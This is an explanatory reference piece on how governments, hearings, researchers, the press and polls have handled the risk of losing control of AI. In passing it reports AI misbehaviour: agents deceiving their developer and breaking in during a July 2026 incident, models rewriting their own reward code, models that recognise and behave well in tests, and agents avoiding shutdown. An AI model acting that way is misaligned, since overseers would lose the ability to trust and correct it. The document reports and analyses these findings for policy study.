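VOA reported that Trump said publicly in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but also that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), however, Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details.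 In September he had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a safeguard that would depend on who holds the office.

### Britain, Canada and the United Nations

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, has gone further than Trump or Xi in saying what control would involve. On 30 November he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of the House of Commons. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

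- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November.

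His evidence came from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In its main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but prefaced this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". It also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This describes a lack of evidence, so the techniques could still turn out to work.

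Burnham read the institute's words about uncertainty to the committee, but his office left them out of its press release, which quotes him on "a dangerous tipping point". A reader who saw only the press release would think the institute was much surer than it was.

Burnham also told the committee that someone had used AI in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months. These are probably cases of misuse, though investigators had not yet identified who was behind the attack on the department, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The attacks may have helped explain the urgency to members of Parliament, but they provide little evidence about whether AI might escape human control.

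The Manchester Compact partly answers the argument from competition, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But G20 members usually adopt agreements by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact. Another difficulty is that the swarm Amodei feared in September could arrive before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then, and his office said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Associated Press reported that the institute's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's.

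In September, a British parliamentary committee called on the government to start with a dedicated domestic AI bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. This is a milder form of Peters's worry, since Britain would wait for other countries before imposing binding rules on its own companies.

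Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that companies should not release dangerous models that people could turn against the public or that "could evade human control". He said such models were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times. Like other rules on deployment, his standard would not have covered the Hugging Face incident.

Six countries, including Canada and France, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does little to reassure a company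 that fears its rivals will go faster.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't force governments to agree, and although Xi has said that he wants a strong role for the UN, Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American support hard to imagine.

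### What does "human control" commit anyone to?

Xi, Bessent and Burnham all want humans to stay in control of AI, but the phrase asks different things of each of them.

| Who | What they committed to or proposed | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Xi | Closer communication with the United States on AI safety | What Chinese companies must do or stop doing |
| Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | A person takes part in any decision to launch a major military operation | What counts as "major", how much the person must do and who would check |
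| Burnham | A G20 agreement that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | How quickly people must be able to step in, and what happens if a developer can't show that they could |
| Paris Call signers | Outside testing and shared alerts | When testing is "appropriate" |

The Hugging Face incident shows how much the wording matters. People were *involved*, since OpenAI's staff designed the test and launched the agents, so OpenAI might have met Bessent's standard if it applied to companies. OpenAI would have failed Burnham's, because for days nobody who could step in knew that anything was going wrong. It would also have failed Xi's if "always" is read literally, although the company later stopped the agents.

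Military use of AI has the same problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how their understanding would work. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to judge it. This is passive loss of control, and the rule that Bessent described would allow it. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

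On 22 November, Alexandr Wang of Meta said it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, VOA reported. If he is right, a government that takes "always under human control" literally would have to prevent anyone from building such a system. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared Wang's essay and called for that, along with an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Xi and Burnham have not said whether their principle of human control would require preventing such systems, and Trump has promised not to allow rules that destroy the technology's potential.

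Liao's more modest advice to both governments was to work out in detail how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and to do so "before paying a terrible price".

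## How can an uncertain risk be explained to lawmakers without misleading them?

What lawmakers should give up to keep people in control of AI depends partly on how likely people are to lose control. On 5 October 2026, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

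Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know." She added that she didn't think it mattered whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said her company should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control.

Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. The other witnesses offered no figure either, and Menin concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

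Press versions of the exchange differ slightly. In Dugan's, Dwyer mentions the chance that something catastrophic "will work", presumably a slip for "will go wrong". Readers can check the wording in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which has a searchable text of the whole ten-hour hearing.

### What would the council have learned from a number?

If Dwyer had said 10%, the council would have learned that someone at OpenAI took the danger seriously, which it could already have gathered from the statement Paul Christiano published in September on joining the company's board. It would not have learned whether "catastrophe" meant a long blackout or the death of everyone, whether she was thinking of next year or the next century, whether she meant only OpenAI's models or anybody's, or what she assumed about new laws. Getting such a number from each of the four companies might have been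 worse than getting none, because the company with the lowest number would have looked the most careful when it might only have been less frank than the others.

A number is still useful, because the council could have asked for it again a year later and, if it had changed, found out why. Asking for a figure also makes a witness choose between a risk of one in ten and one in a million, while "I don't know" is compatible with both.

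Dwyer's argument was better than Menin allowed. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, nobody needs to know whether the true figure is 1% or 20% to see that something must change. But the argument requires more of OpenAI than Dwyer seemed to notice. She didn't know the chance, so she couldn't know that it was below 1%. By her own standard, OpenAI would have to show that the chance was below 1% before training its next model, which means making a claim about the number. Menin might have got further by asking what the "extremely strong case" would contain, who would judge it, and whether OpenAI had made one for the models it was training that week.

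The size of the risk also affects decisions beyond whether to train a particular model. In the simplified race between the United States and China described earlier, each country would keep an agreement to slow down if the risk from racing was 10%, but would be tempted to cheat if it was 2%.

### What would a better answer contain?

Here is the kind of thing a company witness could say in under a minute. The figures are invented.

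> I use "catastrophe" to mean that AI agents nobody can stop cause more than a million deaths. Our safety researchers' estimates of the chance of that by the end of 2030, if companies keep automating AI research at today's pace and no new law passes, range from 1% to 30%, and half are 8% or higher. We have good evidence that agents will deceive us, because ours did in July, but only weak evidence that they could survive an attempt to shut them down, because ours didn't. If outside evaluators could check our models during training, most of us would lower our estimates by about a third.

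A council member who heard this would know the event, the time span, the conditions, the evidence and the spread of opinion. The spread shows that colleagues with the same information gave estimates that differ by a factor of thirty, which a single figure would hide, and the evidence shows which part of the forecast is based on something that has happened.

Witnesses probably leave out the conditions their risk estimates depend on more often than anything else, and lawmakers need those conditions more than anyone else does. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2024) traced much of the disagreement among experts to their different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well that will work, and how fast AI will improve. A forecaster therefore has to guess, among other things, what legislators will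 do. A witness speaking to legislators can avoid that guess by giving one estimate of the risk if a bill passes and another if it fails. The difference between them is an estimate of how much the bill would reduce the risk, which is more useful to someone about to vote than either number alone.

The answer's obvious weakness is that a company would be reporting on itself. It could choose which researchers to ask, or ask them in a meeting where nobody wants to give the highest figure. The council could partly address this by asking for anonymous estimates and the exact question the researchers were asked.

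### How the *International AI Safety Report* words the disagreement

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which governments commissioned in 2023, handles this uncertainty by describing expert opinion in words and giving no probability. Its interim edition of May 2024, to which 75 experts contributed, says that some researchers consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider such scenarios "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". It adds that the disagreement is hard to resolve because there is no agreed way to assess the likelihood.

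Research on instrumental convergence is an example of evidence that hasn't settled the question of AI loss of control. In mathematical models, many idealised agents that plan well enough gather resources and avoid being switched off. But most of that research assumes that the agent's goal is random, while developers have a good deal of influence over a model's goals. One researcher can therefore read the results as a warning about any capable agent, while another can read them as applying only to agents that nobody would build.

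The January 2025 edition described the same three groups with small changes. The middle group now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk, and the sentence added a time span, "the next several years". Both editions reported broad agreement that the AI available at the time could not cause a loss of control. By February 2026 that reassurance was more qualified because the contributors saw early signs of the necessary capabilities, as described at the start of this reference.

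This wording is fair to everyone involved, which helps to explain why so many experts could sign it, but it is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know how the experts divide. "Some think this, others think that" makes the groups sound equal in size even when they aren't. Readers also can't tell whether the move from "low" to "modest" reflects a change in expert opinion or a different choice of adjective. The surveys give exact percentages for beliefs that may be very imprecise. A lawmaker would do best to read this wording and the surveys together.

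### Do people understand words for probability?

Climate scientists have faced the same problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines each of its probability words as a fixed range. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words that way by showing them sentences from the panel's reports and asking what probability the scientists had in mind. They published an American study in 2009 and a much larger one, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, in 2014.

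In both studies, people read "very likely" as less likely than the panel intended and "very unlikely" as more likely, so their answers were closer to 50%. In the American study, people's readings also varied with their politics and views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, readers came closer to the intended meaning, and the pattern held across languages.

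At AI hearings, vague words may exaggerate small risks and play down large ones. A sceptic who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means one in a thousand might leave a council member thinking of one in five. At the New York hearing, Alex Turner said that "With reasonably high chance" the country was racing to build its own adversary in misaligned AI. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but that may be a different risk, since an AI can be misaligned without taking over. A member who heard only the first phrase could have taken it to mean almost anything from 30% to 90%.

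Many witnesses probably avoid giving wide numerical ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them less believable. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, which appeared alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A witness who gives a range may therefore lose less credibility than one who says vaguely that nobody can be sure.

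The finding about words probably applies well to a risk that has never happened, because it concerns whether listeners understand what the speaker meant, which doesn't depend on whether the speaker is right. The finding about trust applies less well. Statisticians count the unemployed from a sample and can calculate how far off they might be, but the range in the invented answer above comes only from people disagreeing, and the truth could easily lie outside it. Participants in these experiments were also ordinary readers with no reason to suspect the source, whereas the council was listening to companies with products to sell.

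Numerical estimates can also mislead by being too precise. "Between 8% and 12%" would sound like a measurement, but no existing method could justify it. "Between 1% and 30%" would be more honest, though a legislator may find its vagueness frustrating.

### What does "weakly plausible" mean?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the evidence without giving a probability. It selects eight properties that researchers think an AI would need to escape control, then grades 19 studies of whether existing systems have them.

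For each study, the reviewers asked three questions. Does the test measure what it is meant to measure, or might a model that seems to deceive only be copying a story from its training data? Does the test cover the whole property or only part of it? Would the result hold outside the laboratory? Three of the reviewers answered independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed badly on any question was rated "speculative". A study with mostly middling ratings was "weakly plausible" if it found the property and "weakly implausible" if it didn't.

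They also checked how much the result depended on their own strictness:

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | If stricter | If more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when someone is testing it) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
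| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, learning the wrong goal | 1 or 2 each | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

Their overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The evidence on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, illustrates this verdict. In one of the two studies, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training in good behaviour didn't eliminate this. But it happened in less than 1% of trials, and only after training that no developer would normally use.

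Most people probably take "weakly plausible" to mean "unlikely", a reading Uuk and colleagues tried hard to prevent. Their label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They wrote that policymakers should treat the assessment as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", for two reasons. First, the studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and the properties might become more dangerous in later ones. Second, no study did well on whether its findings would hold in real use, so the weak grade reflects the tests more than the models.

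Later events have supported the warning. The reviewers searched for studies only until August 2025, so they did not assess the July 2026 break-in, in which agents deceived their developer outside any scenario designed to make them do it. Their doubts about situational awareness also look dated, given what witnesses told the Senate about models that recognise tests. But it would be just as wrong to present the review as scientific confirmation that people will lose control of AI. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight judgements into one estimate, because nobody knows how the properties interact.

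Half of the six reviewers list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, as an employer. Their lukewarm verdict is not what a campaign would want, which suggests that they were careful. The reviewers also admit that they chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, which probably favours striking results. Even so, they graded none of the evidence for a dangerous property better than weak.

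They suggest that strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, since nobody should let an AI try to escape in earnest to see if it can. On this view, regulators should expect less evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks. That is reasonable up to a point, but it calls for caution because anyone who fears something untestable can say the same. The argument gives regulators a reason not to be reassured by missing evidence, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

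### Act early or wait?

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called the difficulty this causes for governments the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on weak evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may come too late.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between passing a law now and waiting depends on. Suppose a loss of control would do 100 points of damage to a country, and legislators don't know whether AI is heading for one. If they pass a law now, it would cost 2 points in lost business and, because they'd have to write it before they understood the problem, would only halve the expected damage. Or they can wait two years and find out. If there is no danger, they lose nothing by waiting. If there is, they can pass a much better law, which also costs 2 points and prevents 90% of the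 damage, as long as the evidence arrives in time. Suppose the chance of that is only one in four.

There is a third option. Legislators could spend half a point now on outside testing and compulsory incident reports, and this might raise the chance of timely evidence to three in four. The expected losses are:

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now | Wait | Pay for evidence, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
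| 1% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 15.6 | 7.3 |

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the expected loss from acting now is 7 points, with 2 from the law itself and 5 from the damage it fails to prevent (10% of 50). The expected loss from waiting is 7.8 points (10% of 78). The 78 is the average loss when the danger is real and the evidence comes in time only one time in four.

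Dwyer's three percentages lead to different choices. At 1%, there is no good case for passing a law now, and paying for evidence makes little difference. At 10% or 20%, passing a law now is better than simply waiting, and paying for evidence is better than either. Dwyer would be closer to right if the loss were much larger. With a loss of 10,000 points, passing a law now would be better than waiting even at 1%.

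The third column depends on the assumption that paying for evidence can produce it in time. Dan Selsam and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree, because they expect models to recognise tests and behave well in them. If they are right and the chance of timely evidence stays at one in four, paying for it is a waste, and at 10% the best choice is to act now. The technical dispute over whether models can tell when they are being tested therefore affects what a legislature should do first.

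The example is simplified. Legislators can amend an early law, which makes acting now less risky than it appears in the example. However, companies that have adapted to a bad law may fight to keep it. Evidence of danger can also be disputed when it arrives, as it was after the Hugging Face incident.

Uuk and colleagues recommend independent assessments of models, incident reporting and more realistic tests. They argue against both ignoring the risk and letting it take attention away from better-documented ones. Chris Painter of METR asked the Senate for roughly the same things.

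### Duct tape and dinosaurs

Most people at a hearing will remember a comparison longer than a percentage, and witnesses have offered plenty of them.

Kokotajlo told the New York council that the companies' safety fixes may turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later", Stan reported. The reward experiment gives this some support, since extra training failed to remove the cheating. But the image is a little too comforting, because anyone can see tape peeling, while Kokotajlo fears a fix that seems to hold because the model has learned to hide the fault.

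His Jurassic Park comparison in the Senate was only about how few of OpenAI's incidents METR had been allowed to investigate, and it was a clear and fair way to make that complaint. But the film is well known, and a senator who thinks of the park will also picture the fences failing, whether or not there is evidence that AI would fail in a similar way.

People who warn about AI often say that developers grow it rather than build it. Turner used both verbs in New York when he spoke of racing "to build and grow our own adversary". The comparison to growing is accurate about what developers don't know. In the interim report, Bengio and colleagues explained that models are "not programmed in the traditional sense". Developers set up a training process, supply a great deal of data, and get a model with up to trillions of adjustable numbers whose workings they mostly can't interpret. Legislators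 used to defects like faulty brakes need to know this, because there may be no line of code to correct. But developers choose the data and the rewards, so the comparison doesn't mean that companies aren't responsible for the result.

OpenAI and 80,000 Hours both called the Hugging Face incident in July a "warning shot". The phrase suggests a deliberate miss by someone who may aim properly next time, but nobody missed on purpose in this incident. It also implies that people would see smaller disasters before a bigger one, which makes waiting seem safe. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the worst cases, people may not be able to detect an incident or recover from it.

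KSAT reported that Jacob Coxon told the council that "Move fast, break things, fix them later" works for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. His comparison draws attention to whether a mistake can be undone, which is also what separates a loss of control from an ordinary failure in the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

Sceptics use comparisons too. Uuk and colleagues cite Christopher Summerfield and co-workers, who liken research on scheming AI to studies in the 1970s in which scientists taught language to apes and read too much into the results. The comparison is a useful caution against saying that OpenAI's agents "volunteered" or "sacrificed themselves", since those words imply motives that nobody has demonstrated. It is less useful to a company deciding how to protect its servers, because an agent can break into them whatever its motives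 are. The interim report made a calming comparison with computer viruses, which have spread for decades and are almost impossible to eradicate, but have not caused the internet to collapse. Viruses show that something can be out of control without being a catastrophe, though they don't plan or change tactics when someone tries to remove them.

### Can anyone test the claim that AI will kill everyone?

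Heidy Khlaaf objects that people who predict extinction don't make claims that evidence could disprove. Scripps News contrasted these predictions with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. A reporter can ask whether SpaceX has a lander, and it doesn't. Nate Soares answered that the details are irrelevant because an AI that keeps improving itself would find methods humans can't imagine, so it is no use asking which weapon it would take. "The worry here is not like what if the AI takes our nukes," he said. He was worried about a system that could start with almost nothing and end up with nuclear weapons of its own.

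Soares's argument has some merit, since a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But that prediction rests on thousands of past games between beginners and grandmasters, and there is no record of humans competing with a superintelligence. Soares is asking legislators to accept his conclusion on the strength of the argument alone.

Eric Xing thought that was fine for a debate but not for legislation, which he said needs "measurable consequences and measurable evidence". For example, he said, recipes for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet attacks are rare because laws and police control the supply of ingredients. Khlaaf likewise pointed out that operators keep nuclear facilities off the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's, got in on a USB drive. Legislators can easily use claims like these, for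 example by checking whether the controls on ingredients still work when an AI places the orders, and paying to strengthen them if they don't.

Khlaaf is right that nobody can test the final claim and report the result, but researchers can test several of the steps that lead to it. They can find out whether models deceive people without being told to, whether safety training removes that behavior, and whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. The 19 studies tested steps like these, and some of the results went against the people who are worried. Kokotajlo also gave a dated forecast, a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. A single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but a committee could ask a witness for ten dated forecasts and score the witness on them.

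The objection also applies to the companies. Nobody can run an experiment to show that a future model will never escape control, so Dwyer's "extremely strong case" would have to rest on the same kind of indirect evidence and argument as Soares's prediction. Scientists can't tell a legislature which side should bear the burden of proof when neither can meet it. In October 2025 the signers of the superintelligence statement put it on the developers. Bessent and Cruz, who think delay is the greater danger, would put it on those who want to stop the developers.

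## How did the press and the public take the warnings?

Most people saw the risk estimates in news stories, where they couldn't ask what a number covered. Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is a good example to trace, because his post was only a few sentences long and outlets in several countries reported it within two days.

Jacob Coxon had just written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger's figure was his personal view and covered "the next decade", to about 2036, so a reporter covering both men in one story had to distinguish their claims.

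### One estimate, several versions

The first of three summary points above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" an estimate of "more than a 10% chance that advanced AI could wipe out humanity this decade". The article itself names only Hubinger and gives his time span correctly. The summary combines his number with Coxon's deadline, producing a claim that neither man made.

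That claim is also much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a chance of about 4% by the end of 2030, so a reader who saw only the summary would think the risk for those years was more than twice as high as that. The exaggeration is larger still if the danger grows as AI improves, as people who fear self-improving systems expect.

Axios, by contrast, understated the warning. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) began with "AI researchers" who had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Almost any disaster has a non-zero chance, so readers couldn't tell from the phrase that Hubinger's figure was at least one in ten.

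Scripps News carried a CNN story that opened with "people in the artificial intelligence industry" who say AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", a phrase that could mean by 2030 or within ten years. The story mentions that the singer Sheryl Crow had reacted with alarm before giving Hubinger's estimate accurately.

Bloomberg's version, which the Greek site Insider.gr summarised, was the most careful of the four. It made clear that the estimate came from one Anthropic employee, who put the chance above 10% within "the next decade". It included only one claim from Coxon, the accusation that companies were gambling with people's lives.

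Other reports changed the warning in smaller ways. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" below the headline and "within the next decade" in its first paragraph. Maxwell (2026) dropped "more than" from the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, which turned a minimum into a best guess. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept both "more than" and the time span.

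| Where | Whose estimate | Chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Anthropic's safety researchers | Over 10% | This decade |
| Los Angeles Times, article | Hubinger's | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Axios, opening | AI researchers' | "Non-zero" | Next decade |
| Bloomberg, in Greek summary | One Anthropic employee's | Over 10% | Next decade |
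| Scripps News, opening | People in the industry | "Could" | Within the decade |
| Scripps News, later | Hubinger's | Over 10% | Within 10 years |

The plural "researchers" has an innocent explanation. Hubinger's post, which Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quoted at length, begins "Jacob is correct here, we really do earnestly believe", and switches to "I personally" in the next sentence. The plural is accurate for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but not for the number, which Hubinger gave as his own view.

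Most of the errors were in headlines, opening lines and summaries, the parts busy people read. A legislator's staff could avoid them all by reading the post itself.

The July statement by AI company employees was also misreported. The Los Angeles Times described it as a letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, but the signers had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

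### What reporters set beside the number

Bloomberg gave readers the most useful comparison for judging whether Hubinger's view was typical, from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in late spring. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. The median AI expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

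Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the experts' figure for 2050, although he was predicting a far worse outcome by an earlier date. When the institute told people to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' estimates roughly doubled but stayed well below his. He might be right, since he knows Anthropic's models and both groups answered before the Hugging Face incident. But the comparison would at least show readers that his estimate is far from the middle. According to Insider.gr, the article's own answer was that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but that it probably won't.

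Scribner told readers that no scientific method can determine the odds and then listed individual guesses, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". The warning is sound, but the list is less helpful because it shows how far apart the extremes are but not where most experts stand.

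Axios also printed a chart from the Delphi study of 272 experts. "Dangerous AI capabilities" ranked highest, with a 21.5% likelihood of catastrophic harm by 2030. That is higher than Hubinger's 10%, but it doesn't show that the experts were more frightened than he is, because Hubinger meant the death of everyone and the study's threshold for a catastrophe was far lower.

Scripps News and the Los Angeles Times relied on arguments instead of surveys. Besides the objections from Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing, Scripps quoted Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy and nuclear risk. Lin thinks programmers are "seduced" by the experience of making a machine come to life, and so expect progress without limit. This may explain why some people believe in doom, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times noted that people had dealt with earlier threats,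 such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing problems as they appeared.

Few of these additions concern loss of control without extinction. After a post like Hubinger's, reporters naturally asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people, and sceptics answered. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was unusual in reporting two of the most important caveats, that Hubinger was not speaking for Anthropic and that he thinks the risk from today's models is low.

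### What the polls asked

Pollsters had already been asking Americans similar questions before the September warnings. YouGov ran a survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, and Android Central reported its questions. The magazine The Argument polled voters in late spring, and its political data director presented the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI.

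The London firm Public First carried out the Politico poll that made news on 16 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed, as did a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

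| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Is it likely that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| | | | Is it likely that humans won't be able to control AI? | 63% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
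| AI Policy Institute | 10 and 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Is the risk of losing control serious, and should Congress ensure that it is addressed? | 84% agree |
| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | 1,202 people | How concerned are you about a threat to human existence? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
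| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | US adults | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

None of the questions, as reported, has a time limit, so a person who expects disaster in 2300 gives the same answer as one who expects it next year. The questions also measure different things. Someone can be concerned about an outcome because it would be terrible, while thinking it very unlikely. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "Moderate" could mean anything from 1% to 40%.

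Wording may account for much of the gap between 53% and 27%. "Destroy humanity" could cover the ruin of civilisation, whereas "go extinct" is hard to misread. The Yahoo answers also suggest that people readily choose "somewhat likely". In the same survey, 60% thought AI would probably become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change, so at least 13% of the sample must have called both that and humanity's destruction likely, a possible but unusual forecast. At least a tenth of the sample expected people to lose control of AI but did not think it likely to destroy humanity, a distinction that much of the press coverage missed.

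The AI Policy Institute's 84% is the figure most relevant to loss of control, but it is probably too high. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this statement combined a claim about the risk with a demand on Congress. The institute also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but its question did not specify the switch's cost or how it would work.

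The institute's other questions are better, because people had to choose between two policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred the same standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. A campaigner could truthfully report that either 63% or 21% of voters want to ban more powerful AI, so anyone quoting either figure should mention the alternative voters were offered. The institute published the full wording of its questions.

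In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans would slow AI but not stop it. The results may also differ because Politico's question offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and neither option fits a person who wants a slowdown.

Democrats and Republicans largely agree about keeping AI under control but differ on whether it is developing too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the two parties were within five points on the off switch and on the risk of losing control. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Slightly fewer than half of all adults put a high priority on competing with China, which officials such as Scott Bessent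 put above everything else. People could choose as many priorities as they liked, though, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for human control.

Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those over 64, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The polls used different samples and questions, and the summer's events came between them, so it isn't clear which pattern is right.

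Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised the university's September results by saying that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The national security specialists surveyed before the incident were also more worried about misuse.

### Did the summer of 2026 change opinions?

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles blog, 2026) argued that belief in the danger rose "on cue" in September, from 53% in a Yahoo poll to 63% in a Politico poll. The two figures aren't safely comparable because the polls worded the question differently. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of disaster might well call it a moderate risk, but would hardly call it likely.

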